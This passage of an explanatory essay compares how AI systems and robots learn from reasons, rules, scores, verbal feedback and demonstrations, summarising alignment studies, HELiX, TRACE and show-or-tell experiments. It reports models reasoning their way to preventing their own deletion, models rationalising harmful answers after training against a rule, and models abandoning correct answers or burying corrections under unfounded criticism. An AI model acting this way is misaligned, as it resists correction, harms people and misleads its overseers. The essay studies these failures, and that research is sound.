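| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative alignment baseline | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this result. The advantage over the baseline was 43 percentage points on the older model but only 7 on the newer one. The baseline was based only on the imitation stage of deliberative alignment, so the table isn't a comparison with everything OpenAI does.

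Midtraining followed by conversations without reasoning still beat conversations with reasoning. This helps developers who want to check a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. They have good grounds not to train on that reasoning directly, and they can use the midtraining documents to teach the reasons instead.

The method also reduces the amount of fine-tuning data needed. After midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a similar misalignment rate. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations contained no reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These figures exclude the midtraining documents, which contained 41 million tokens (words or parts of words). The advantage disappeared when Qwen3-32B trained on the largest sets of conversations with reasoning, where both methods brought misalignment close to zero.

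These results support giving reasons, but they are weaker evidence about cases that nobody foresaw. The models had to apply the reasons in an unfamiliar setting, but the researchers had written the spec to address self-preservation, the same problem they then tested. The Decoder also notes that the study covered only one kind of misalignment and didn't test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

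Related methods have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training on papers, news stories and fiction about AIs that face a choice between good and bad behaviour, including why each AI rejected the alternative. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that some of the effects in OpenAI's study disappeared after the model was trained further for other abilities.

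### How far examples of right action can go

Kutasov and colleagues more directly compared training on right actions with and without good reasoning. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in scenarios similar to those in their misalignment tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions about ethics and openness, and removed the instructions before training. In these transcripts, the assistant more often discussed its values as well as acting on them. Training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

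The instructions for that set also encouraged the assistant to be open and to leave final decisions to humans, so the transcripts may have differed in more than their reasoning. A second result makes reasons a more convincing explanation. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, reducing misbehaviour to about 1%. The assistant in those conversations never faces the dilemma itself, so a model that only copied actions would have had little to learn from them.

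Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, study in theory when examples of right action are enough. They are economists, and their model covers employees and children as well as AI. A principal, such as the owner, trains an agent whose preferences differ from the principal's by some bias. The principal never gives reasons, and only chooses some situations and prescribes an action in each. The model makes three assumptions:

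- The agent does what it was trained to do in the situations that training covered.
- In all other situations, it does whatever is best according to its own preferences.
- Training changes those preferences. The agent adopts the new bias that minimises a weighted average of its loss under the old bias and its loss under the new one.

Training on the laptop can therefore change what the robot does near a phone, but usually not by the full amount. As a simplified example, suppose the owner wants cups to stay 40 centimetres from both devices but trains the robot only with the laptop. Before training, the robot has no preference for keeping any distance. Training teaches it to keep cups 40 centimetres from the laptop but leaves it preferring only half that distance, so it keeps them only 20 centimetres from the phone.

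If the owner prescribes 48 centimetres instead, the robot will stay 8 centimetres too far from the laptop and keep 24 centimetres from the phone, which is 16 centimetres too close. The sum of the squared errors falls from 400 to 320. Gao and Wolitzky call this over-correction and find that the best training generally involves it. The best training also uses situations chosen partly for their effect on behaviour in other situations.

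All of this depends on the lesson spreading beyond the laptop. If any pattern of preferences is possible, the robot can adopt one that fits its training at the laptop but leaves it as careless as before around phones. Generalisation then has no value, and the owner should train the situations where training helps most directly. The same is true if the owner wants training that holds up under many possible patterns of preferences, as long as these allow for a fully aligned robot. Under a more pessimistic standard, under-correcting the robot or not training it at all can be best.

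The cheese experiment suggests what a reason could add to this model. The same examples were consistent with at least two patterns of preferences, and the documents steered each copy towards one. Similarly, a robot that knows spills are the problem has little basis for caring about laptops but not phones. Gao and Wolitzky don't model reasons, though, and their first assumption is generous, since Claude Sonnet 4 still misbehaved in 15% of test cases after training on thousands of very similar ones.

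### More reasons or more rules

A developer can fill the gaps left by a short list of rules by explaining the reasons behind them or by adding more rules. Li and colleagues compared the two remedies by writing three specs with the same five core rules. One stated the rules without explanation, another explained the values and motives behind each rule, and a third divided the rules into many detailed subrules. The second and third were equally long, so any difference in their results wasn't due to length.

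Both additions reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules, so more detailed rules are a reasonable alternative to explanations when a developer has a good idea of what might go wrong. Detail also helps with principles. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than general advice to behave like an ethical human.

The explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to excuse a harmful act. For instance, a model with a rule about irreversible actions might argue that it should prevent its own deletion because deletion is irreversible. With bare rules, the rate of policy misuse was 20% for Qwen2.5-32B and 6% for Qwen3-32B. Subrules reduced these rates to 12% and 2%, and explanations to 2% and 0%.

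This is plausible because a rule against irreversible actions normally exists to stop an agent from doing damage that people can't undo. A model that understands this is less likely to mistake the rule for permission to protect itself. Similarly, if the coffee robot knows only that drinks must not pass over the laptop, it might push the laptop off the table to clear its path.

### The case for firm rules

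A reason also gives the learner grounds for making exceptions. Suppose the owner explains that a spill would ruin the laptop, and the robot decides that cups with lids can take the direct route over it. This saves 3 seconds per delivery, or 50 minutes over 1,000 deliveries. If 1% of the lids are loose and the robot doesn't notice, it will carry 10 cups with loose lids over the laptop. If one of those 10 spills, the owner loses a laptop to save 50 minutes. A flat ban would have been better, even though the robot's reasoning was sound and it was right about 99% of the lids.

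Firm rules are also easier to check. Anyone watching a recording can see whether a cup passed over the laptop. To check whether the robot acted on the reason for the rule, the owner would have to judge how likely a spill was and what information about the lid was available to the robot.

Principles are especially hard to check when they conflict. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between principles in model specs. Leading models from four developers prioritized different principles, and the researchers found thousands of cases where a spec contradicted itself or allowed more than one interpretation. More explanation could settle some of these conflicts, but it also adds text that needs interpreting.

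Khursheed and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that giving reasons may not help much. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules. The first gave no reasons. In the second, the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to favour America. Its reason for avoiding harm, for example, was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

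The training did teach the models their reasons. When the researchers asked the models to explain a choice, the second cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. But the models differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty. The third did slightly better on agentic misalignment, misbehaving about as often as the original model, while the other two misbehaved somewhat more often.

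The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking a rule by answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through this training, the models with constitutions gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests of this kind, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the rates were about the same. The type of constitution made little difference, and a model that had never learned the rule against harm resisted for about as long.

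In 92% of their harmful answers, the models reasoned that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One model called a shiv, a makeshift knife, "just a small weapon". In response to a request about stolen credit cards, the model given only rules noted that the crime wasn't violent, while the one also given reasons decided that the user only wanted an analysis.

This casts doubt on whether giving reasons prevents excuses, but it doesn't favour bare rules either, since the models that learned them made excuses just as often. The rule forbade helping with "serious harm", a phrase that leaves plenty to argue about whether or not the rule is explained. There is much less to argue about when a rule names a visible event, such as a cup passing over a laptop.

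The two studies are also less contradictory than they look. Li and colleagues explained each rule at length and never rewarded their models for breaking one, whereas Khursheed and colleagues mostly used a single, rather odd reason and then trained directly against the rule. Khursheed and colleagues also tested only one small model and trained it once on each constitution, so they could have missed modest differences between the constitutions. Kutasov and colleagues, who favour teaching reasons, don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

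*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that a forbidden option should be made unavailable when no gain should outweigh the norm against it and violations can be specified in advance. For the robot, this could mean a lock that stops the arm from moving over a laptop. The lock works regardless of what the robot has learned or how it reasons, but it can't cover objects that nobody thought to list.

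### Firm limits that come with reasons

Developers can give reasons for most behaviour and still keep a few firm limits, as Anthropic does with the hard constraints in its 2026 constitution. Li and colleagues contrast the constitution's reliance on judgement with the clearer rules of OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec.

The difference is one of emphasis. OpenAI's document also gives reasons for many of its rules, and it sets firm limits that neither users nor the developers who build on its models can override.

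The owner could give both the rule and the reason by saying "never carry drinks over my laptop, because a spill would ruin it", and let the robot use the reason only to extend the rule to more cases. The robot would then keep coffee away from phones and borrowed books too, but it couldn't decide that a lid makes it safe to carry coffee over the laptop. It would take some unnecessary detours with tightly closed cups, each adding 3 seconds.

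## How much more a sentence can tell than a score

A robot clearly learns more from "never carry drinks over my laptop, because a spill would ruin it" than from a score of −1, but how much more is harder to quantify. In the regression example, a few well-chosen scores moved the robot's weights most of the way to those it learned from one sentence. In other problems, a learner that sees only scores can need thousands of times as many attempts.

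Tayal and colleagues think it is still unclear when verbal feedback lets an agent learn from fewer attempts. *Provably Learning from Language Feedback* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory that addresses this most directly. It is an earlier version of the paper that contrasted a bare reward with a comment on a story summary.

### A learner that never sees its reward

In each round, the learner takes an action a and receives a piece of text o. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it. The researchers use it only to measure how well the learner is doing.

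The learner keeps a set of hypotheses about its situation. Each hypothesis η specifies the reward of every action and the feedback the teacher would tend to give. For the coffee robot, one hypothesis might be "the owner dislikes having drinks above electronics and complains when it happens". The learner must be able to work out the rewards a hypothesis implies and judge whether the feedback it received fits that hypothesis. It doesn't have to predict the teacher's words, which would be much harder.

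A verifier, which can be a language model, makes this judgement. It gives each combination of action, feedback and hypothesis a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1, where 0 means they are consistent.

Suppose the robot carries coffee over the laptop while considering three hypotheses: the owner has no limit, the limit covers laptops, or it covers all electronics. A score of 0 rules out the first and fits the other two equally well, while the feedback "Not over electronics" fits only the third.

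### The transfer eluder dimension

Xu and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by its transfer eluder dimension, the length of the longest list of actions in which every action could still surprise the learner. An action can surprise the learner if two hypotheses assign it different rewards and the learner can't tell them apart from the feedback on the earlier actions. After a score of 0 for crossing the laptop, crossing a phone could still be a surprise, because the second and third hypotheses assign it different rewards. It couldn't surprise a learner who had been told "not over electronics".

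Formally, an action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, o, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε²

also satisfies

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

Here H is the set of all hypotheses, E is the average over the feedback the teacher would give if η′ were true, ℓ_min is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis could achieve on that feedback, and r_η(a) is the reward of a under η. The first condition means that η explains the feedback from η′ almost as well as possible. The second means that a has almost the same reward under both hypotheses. If some pair of hypotheses meets the first condition but not the second, a is ε-transfer independent of the earlier actions. The dimension, dim_TE(H, ℓ, ε), is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-transfer independent of those before it.

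The ordinary eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, uses rewards in both conditions, so it measures how hard a problem is for a learner that sees its rewards. Xu and colleagues prove that the transfer version is no larger, after rescaling the loss, as long as the feedback reveals every difference in reward between hypotheses. Such feedback is never harder to learn from than the reward itself. Some useful comments don't meet this condition. For example, "Not over the laptop" doesn't show whether the owner minds a little or a lot, which a score on a fine scale might reveal.

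Random text fits every hypothesis equally well, so the robot could cross the laptop a hundred times and learn nothing about the next crossing. The list of possible surprises therefore never ends, and the dimension is infinite. The theory then guarantees nothing, and no theory could, because a learner that sees neither its reward nor informative text can only guess.

### Five steps with ten options each

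The clearest example in the paper is a maths problem with a hidden solution of L steps, each chosen from |S| options. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With 10 options at each of 5 steps, there are 100,000 possible solutions.

The table shows how the dimension grows under four kinds of feedback, ignoring constants. The last column directly counts how many times a learner that never repeats a known mistake could fail before it succeeds.

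| Feedback | Order of the dimension | With 10 options and 5 steps | Most failures possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | \|S\|^L | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| Which step is the first error | \|S\| × L | 50 | 45 |
| The correction for the first error | L | 5 | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a right-or-wrong score, each failure rules out only one of the 100,000 possible solutions. A learner that also finds out that its first step was wrong can rule out all 10,000 solutions that begin with that step. If the first error is in the third step, the learner knows that the first two steps are right, and only 900 solutions remain.

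That is a huge reduction, but it doesn't require words. A score that counted the correct steps before the first error would contain the same information and also bring the difficulty down to 50. Someone who thinks a score is enough can fairly object that the example compares words with an unusually poor score. The objection is weaker when the feedback gives the correct step, because a number could identify that step only by serving as a code for it, and then it would no longer measure how good the attempt was.

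The learner in the example also starts with no idea which steps are plausible, so it guesses at random and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting the whole solution right. A language model that picks the right option 90% of the time at each step will succeed in 59% of its attempts, so it will soon produce a correct solution, which even a right-or-wrong score can confirm.

Other theoretical work supports this qualification. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) finds that scoring each step has no inherent statistical advantage over giving a single total for the whole attempt when the data cover the relevant behaviour well. However, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) argues that learning from rewards alone can stall when success is rare. The advantage of a detailed comment is therefore largest for tasks the agent can't yet do.

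### When one rule settles more than many demonstrations

Demonstrations do best in the last row of the table because the problem never changes. The teacher gives the learner the answer, and the learner can keep repeating it without understanding any of the steps.

Xu and colleagues extend their theory to changing situations, where the learner sees the situation before it acts, by treating each pair of situation and action as a single action. They state that their analysis carries over directly, but they don't redo the four-way comparison for this case, and the ranking can change.

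The following example illustrates this but isn't a result from the paper. Each day, one of 20 kinds of object lies under the robot's short route, and the owner wants the robot to go around some kinds and over the others. Any combination of kinds could be the ones to go around, so the robot starts with about a million hypotheses. A demonstration shows what the owner wants for that day's object and leaves the other 19 kinds open. By the paper's definition, the dimension is 20.

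If the objects turn up at random, the robot will have seen about 13 of the 20 kinds after 20 demonstrations. It will need about 72 demonstrations on average to see them all. The rule "Never over anything electronic" covers all 20 kinds from the first day, provided the robot can recognise electronics. If the owner repeats the rule after every delivery, the dimension is 1.

Demonstrations also lose their advantage over scores here. With only two routes, a low score for one means that the owner wanted the other, and the dimension for a right-or-wrong score is also 20.

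The illustration favours the rule by assuming that the robot has no expectations about which objects go together. If the robot knew that the owner's limit was one of eight simple rules, three well-chosen demonstrations could be enough, since each could eliminate half of the remaining rules. If the owner's preferences followed no pattern, the "rule" would be a list of objects. The owner could still recite it on the first day, but would have to think of every object on it.

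### What the guarantee assumes

The theory needs three things from the learner and its feedback.

The learner can find the true hypothesis only if it is among those it considers. Suppose the owner objects because of a video call, but every hypothesis the robot considers is about which objects drinks may damage. The robot will settle on whichever of these fits the comments best, perhaps "electronics", and more comments may only make it more confident in that wrong answer.

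The learner must also be able to interpret the words. If the verifier doesn't connect "not near my work machine" with the laptop, it may reject the correct hypothesis or fail to reject a wrong one. Occasional misjudgements do no lasting harm if they cancel out. But if the verifier is off by Δ on average, Xu and colleagues estimate that the learner may lose extra reward on the order of √Δ in every round. Ignoring constants, an average error of 0.01 could therefore reduce the reward by a tenth of its maximum each round, and more practice wouldn't remove this loss.

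Finally, the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other. An owner who sometimes blames the laptop by mistake can still meet this condition. But if the owner always blames the laptop when the real worry is the carpet, the feedback is biased, and the robot will learn the wrong limit even from clear sentences.

Misleading comments may do less damage when the learner has another source of information. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which analyses a system for matching users with language models, adds language to a standard method of learning by trial. In its analysis, one unit of informative language lowers the bound on lost reward by one unit, and one unit of misleading language raises it by at most one. The harm from each misleading comment is limited, but it adds up if such comments continue.

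### HELiX

To show that a learner can use such feedback, Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm called HELiX, short for Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration. It repeats these steps:

1. Add up each hypothesis's losses on the feedback so far, and discard hypotheses that fit clearly worse than the best one.
2. Check whether some action is the best one under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it.
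3. Otherwise, find the hypothesis that promises the highest reward, and take the action that is best under it.
4. Receive the feedback and return to the first step.

The third step is deliberately optimistic. If the promising hypothesis is right, the learner earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the feedback may help eliminate it. The second step prevents pointless exploration, because once the remaining hypotheses all imply the same action, the learner doesn't need to find out which is true. For example, if the detour is best under both "laptops" and "electronics" when the table holds only a laptop, the robot can take it.

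Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always taking the best action. Over T rounds, the regret of HELiX is at most of the order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √dim_TE

where N is roughly the number of hypotheses that differ in a way the verifier can detect. This ignores constants and some logarithmic factors. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but slowly, since the learner needs 16 times as many rounds to halve the bound on it. With a more regular verifier loss, such as a squared error, the bound grows with √T and 4 times as many rounds are enough.

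The number of hypotheses matters little, because squaring it raises the bound by only 19%. The dimension matters more, since reducing it from 100,000 to 50 makes the bound about 45 times smaller, other things being equal. But the bound only limits how badly HELiX can do, so a high dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Xu and colleagues describe problems where the feedback always reveals the best action but nothing about the rewards of the others. The dimension can then be unlimited, even though the learner only has to take the action the feedback reveals. HELiX handles this case in its second step.

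### HELiX in Battleship and Minesweeper

Nobody can list every hypothesis that a language could express, so the practical version of HELiX asks a language model for a few. In the experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed three hypotheses at each turn, each with an action, and then scored every action under every hypothesis. If one action scored highest under all three hypotheses, the agent took it. Otherwise, it took the action with the highest single score.

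In Battleship, the agent had 20 turns to sink three hidden ships. After each shot, it learned whether it had hit a ship and saw an updated map. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to open the safe squares without hitting a mine, using the numbers on the squares it had opened. The researchers kept a hidden score, awarding, for example, half a point for hitting a ship without sinking it and 0.2 points for opening a safe square.

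HELiX earned clearly more reward in both games than the same model proposing one thought and one action at a time. The best version also compared each proposed action with random ones to break ties. The gains came with a drawback, which the table shows for the version without random actions.

| Game | Tokens, one thought at a time | Tokens, HELiX | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | 698,873 | 2,812,856 | 4.02 |
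| Minesweeper | 553,389 | 2,064,156 | 3.73 |

Scoring three actions under three hypotheses could have used nine times as many tokens as the simple method. Xu and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to games that ended sooner. A variant without the check for agreement used even more tokens, 4.51 times the baseline in Battleship, and still performed worse than the best version, so extra computation doesn't explain all of the improvement.

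The researchers also checked 10 Battleship games by hand and found that the model's hypotheses included the true one in about 96% of turns. That is reassuring for a game with simple rules, but some hypotheses were poor. In one transcript, the model looked for a two-cell ship, although the paper describes ships of three, four and five cells. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

These games are decent evidence that a learner benefits from considering several explanations of its feedback, but weak evidence on whether words tell it more than scores, because every agent received the same feedback and none had to learn from a score alone. The regret bound is also uninformative for games this short. Over 20 rounds, its main term is about 21 even with a dimension of only 5, while an agent that can earn at most 1 per round can't lose more than 20.

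### Testing a limit before adopting it

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much it helps a learner to be told a specific limit. The learner has to discover several hidden requirements, such as the decade and genre of a film that a user wants. A comment like "I wanted something from the 90s" applies to every film the learner might suggest next. But a learner that adopts the wrong requirement after misreading a comment may permanently rule out all the right films.

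Their algorithm, TRACE, therefore treats a requirement it extracts from a comment as a proposal. It suggests several films that meet the requirement, and adopts the requirement only if no reply contradicts it. If TRACE is testing "from the 1980s" and receives the comment about the 90s, it drops that proposal and tests the 90s next. "I wanted a comedy" doesn't contradict "from the 1980s", so TRACE continues the test and keeps "comedy" for later.

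A second version of TRACE receives the same comments but uses them only to detect contradictions. It has to pick its proposals at random from all H candidate requirements, so the number of tests it needs grows with H. For the version that uses the requirements named in the comments, the number grows with K/p instead, where K is the number of hidden requirements and p is the minimum chance that an informative comment yields one the learner still lacks. With 1,000 candidates, 3 hidden requirements and a p of one half, the version that only detects contradictions needs on the order of 1,000 tests, and the other needs on the order of 6. This result assumes the learner never extracts a requirement the user doesn't have.

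In experiments with Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the version that used the names also needed fewer tests as the number of candidates grew. On a film recommendation task, it found a suitable film in 73% of cases within 20 suggestions and in 86% within 60. Language models that received the same comments in their prompts reached at most 42% and 48%. When the researchers corrupted some of the extracted requirements, TRACE held up better than a learner that adopted each one immediately, as long as TRACE could still recognise a contradiction.

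## When telling works better than showing, and when words mislead

TRACE can use a comment like "I wanted something from the 90s" because its possible requirements include decades. A comment is less useful when the teacher and learner don't share such categories. Experiments in which people teach each other a simple game show how much shared categories matter and directly compare telling with showing.

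### Simple rules and complicated ones

In the main experiment of *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) had 208 pairs of people play a game much like the one in their earlier study of free-form comments. Every object was blue or pink, a square or a triangle, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds. Some kinds earned a point and the others lost one. As before, only the teacher could see the values. After each eight-second round, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the same level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to say what each kind was worth.

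The rules had three levels of complexity. The simplest used one property (for example, all pink objects are good). The next used two (for example, solid pink objects and hollow blue ones are good), and the hardest used all three properties.

Learners knew less about the more complex rules, whether their partners taught by demonstration or by chat. But demonstrations lost more of their effect than chat messages did, so the advantage of telling grew with complexity.

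Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. If the teacher collected mostly triangles, for instance, the learner might conclude that triangles were good and everything else was bad. The statistical evidence for this tendency is fairly weak, and even the chat teachers struggled to convey the hardest rule. But at the middle level, a learner who simplifies the rule to "pink is good" will be right about only four of the eight kinds, no better than guessing.

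The teachers were partly responsible for the gap. In a second experiment, 75% of the demonstrations earned the highest score possible on the level. Few teachers seem to have chosen their moves to rule out a wrong idea, unlike the volunteers who wandered across safe tiles for an observer. A player who collects as much as possible in 8 seconds leaves some objects behind because they are bad and others because they are too far away, and an observer can't easily tell which is which. More deliberate demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

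For the coffee robot, "no drinks over electronics" depends on one property of the object below, so a few demonstrations might teach it about as well as words. "Open cups must stay away from electronics, but cups with lids can go over them" combines two properties, and words taught that kind of rule better in the experiment. The game also made learning from demonstrations easier than it would be in a real room, because the learners had only three properties to consider.

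### When the teacher and the learner see different things

The second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why words worked. Sumers and colleagues hid the colour, shape and fill of the objects from some teachers, who could still see where each object was and whether it was good. Telling became much less effective, while showing was almost unaffected.

A teacher who can't see that an object is pink has to write something like "top left the top 2 are negative", which is true but useless in the next round, when the objects have moved. These teachers wrote more than the others, but their learners learned less. One teacher listed the value of every object in every round, which gives a learner more information than any demonstration, but most found this too difficult. Even with the simplest rule, their learners scored lower than learners who watched demonstrations.

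At the middle level, chat teachers and their learners rated the task easy when both could see the properties and hard when only the learner could. Teachers who demonstrated found it easy in both cases, but their learners, who had to do most of the work of finding the rule, found it hard.

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) had earlier found the same pattern with a more detailed rule. An object's shape determined whether it was good, bad or worthless, and its colour determined how good or bad it was, on a scale from −10 to 10. The table gives the average final scores of 164 pairs.

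| Teaching method | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chat messages from teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes didn't help on average.

When both players saw the same things, telling and showing led to almost equal scores, but only learners taught by chat gave the right weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. Those who watched demonstrations had a broader but less precise idea of what was valuable. Many chat teachers mentioned the best objects immediately and explained only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. Similarly, the owner who says "never over the laptop" teaches the robot exactly what to do about the laptop and nothing about the carpet.

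Words are most useful when the teacher and the agent share the concepts that a rule depends on. "Electronics" is an efficient word only if a robot can recognise electronics. If it can't, its owner may do better to guide its arm. Sumers and colleagues suggest demonstrating the general behaviour first and then making specific corrections in words.

Both studies were about sorting objects into good and bad, a task that suits language. The 2023 paper notes that people in music, dance, sport and cooking still rely heavily on demonstrations, even though these fields have large specialist vocabularies.

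### Agents that invent their own language

Human teachers and learners start with thousands of words in common. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) asked whether language would still have an advantage without that shared vocabulary. They trained pairs of neural networks as teacher and student. The teacher was given the value of each colour and shape, and the student had to pick the best of three objects. The teacher could either send a message of ten symbols, which meant nothing at first, or show the student two examples of good choices.

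With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations prepared the student better than messages did for games that the pair hadn't trained on. As the number of colours and shapes rose to six each, students that learned from demonstrations got worse, while those that received messages kept performing well and overtook them. One likely reason is that the number of possible three-object choices rises from 84 to 7,140, so two examples cover much less of the game, while a message that amounts to "red is good" still covers every red object.

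Messages also worked better than demonstrations when the teacher knew less. When teachers had trained on only 5% of the possible sets of values, students that saw demonstrations did no better than chance, but those that received messages did much better. In one run, such a teacher used only two different messages, so each must have conveyed something general, such as which colours tended to be good.

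These results suggest that language's advantage doesn't come entirely from the concepts people already share. But the networks still had to learn shared meanings for their symbols, and they trained for 128,000 games, which is too long for an owner correcting a robot at home.

### Instructions and descriptions

Even when the owner and the robot share the necessary concepts, the owner has to choose between an instruction, such as "go round the left side of the table", and a description, such as "I don't like drinks above electronics". Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, work out when each is more helpful. The answer depends on the learner's autonomy, which they measure by its horizon H, the number of choices it will make using what it has just heard. The average value of a remark is

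U = (U_now + (H − 1) × U_later) / H

where U_now is the reward that the remark leads to in the present situation, and U_later is the average reward it leads to in situations the speaker can't foresee.

Suppose the instruction earns 2 on today's delivery and nothing on later ones, when the table looks different. The description earns 1.5 today, because the robot may still choose a slightly awkward route, and 1 on each later delivery. The instruction is better for a single delivery, but the description averages 1.25 against 1 over two deliveries and 1.05 against 0.2 over ten. An owner who stays in the room can give instructions, but one who plans to leave the robot alone should describe what matters. A description can also cover things that aren't there yet, such as a phone that somebody will put on the table tomorrow.

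People seem to choose their words this way. The researchers asked 99 people to advise imaginary tourists picking mushrooms. Each tourist would visit one patch that the adviser could see, plus zero, one or three others that the adviser couldn't. Across 2,772 pieces of advice, the participants favoured instructions when the visible patch was the only one and descriptions when there were others.

The form of a remark is therefore evidence of how broadly the speaker means it to apply. Sumers and colleagues built a learner that uses this evidence to estimate the speaker's horizon and the values of the mushrooms together. In new patches, it earned an average of 0.94 per choice, versus 0.79 for a learner that took each remark literally. Two learners that each assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91. The participants chose their advice from menus, so the form of a remark may be harder to identify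 in ordinary speech.

### Asking for the right demonstration

In the experiments so far, the teacher does the talking. Merker and colleagues, whose model of inattentive demonstrators explains why a robot may overlook the laptop, have the robot speak too. When a feature varies a lot between demonstrations, the robot names it, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. A language model first removes features that people would probably consider irrelevant, so that the robot doesn't ask pointless questions.

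Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm that carried a mug. In one condition the arm asked for more demonstrations, in another it first showed the route it would currently take, and in the third it named the feature. The robot's learned reward improved only in the third condition, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell by 0.018 in the first and 0.016 in the second. People who had watched the robot's route often misjudged which feature was the problem.

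These differences are small, and most of the improvement seems to come from how the robot used the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, it assumed that the person was attending mainly to that feature and weighted the demonstrations accordingly. Without this weighting, the learned reward fell by 0.017 in the third condition too. With the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But the weighting is justified only if the robot knows what the person was attending to, and it can infer this from having named the feature. Participants said they had concentrated on the named feature.

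This is modest support for combining words and demonstrations. The robot always named the right feature, and participants already knew everything it was supposed to take into account. Participants didn't find this way of teaching less work, and only five liked it best, the same number who preferred seeing the robot's route.

### Wrong criticism

The human teachers in these experiments knew the right answer, but real critics are sometimes mistaken. If their mistakes consistently favour a wrong hypothesis, HELiX's guarantee no longer holds, and a learner needs to judge the criticism before acting on it.

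*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models respond to unreliable criticism. A model answered a question, received criticism from a judge, and could then change its answer. Some judges objected to every answer and others only to correct ones. Some gave no reasons, some invented evidence, and some quoted real web pages. The researchers told the answering model to assess the criticism and revise its answer only if that was justified.

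On a set of multiple-choice science questions, one round of criticism without reasons reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.5% to 76.0%. The accuracy of o4-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, fell only from 98% to 93%. Invented evidence could lower accuracy more than criticism without reasons. It reduced Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy from 89.6% to 68.0%, while criticism without reasons reduced it by about 6 percentage points.

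Bayes' rule shows how much weight such criticism deserves. Suppose a model is right 96.5% of the time, and a critic correctly judges 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. The critic will wrongly reject 9.65% of all answers and rightly reject 3.15%. A rejected answer is therefore still right about 75% of the time, and the model should normally keep it. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a rejected answer has just a 7% chance of being right, so the model should look for another. Neither always obeying criticism nor always ignoring it works well in both cases.

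Real evidence for a wrong answer had the largest effect, cutting accuracy by more than 50% for GPT-4o and o3-mini. This drop is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers kept only questions for which web searches repeatedly found plausible support for a wrong answer. One question was which product can be made from petroleum. The expected answer was plastic bottles, but the judge could point out that aluminium smelters use a material made from crude oil. It is reasonable for a model to reconsider after reading this. Several rounds of criticism also made models switch back and forth between answers, which is harder to defend.

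All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem hasn't disappeared. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model for predicting chemical reactions. When researchers told the model its answers were wrong, whether or not they were, it abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. If 40 of its 100 answers were right, it would lose between 9 and 13 of them and gain about 4. The paper concludes that the model treated criticism as an order to change its answer, not as evidence about whether the answer was right. Training made this worse. After the first stage of training, accuracy was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with negative feedback than with a neutral request to review the answer. After the third stage, it was about 9 points lower. This was a specialised model, so general-purpose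 ones may do better.

Models also object less to a false statement when the user attributes it to a textbook rather than a friend, according to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026). Trusting textbooks more is sensible, but the models often failed to point out errors that they could identify when asked to check the statement. When they did correct the user, they mixed in agreement that made the correction easy to miss. An owner who gives a robot mistaken feedback may therefore never learn of the mistake.

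### Vague comments and ignored ones

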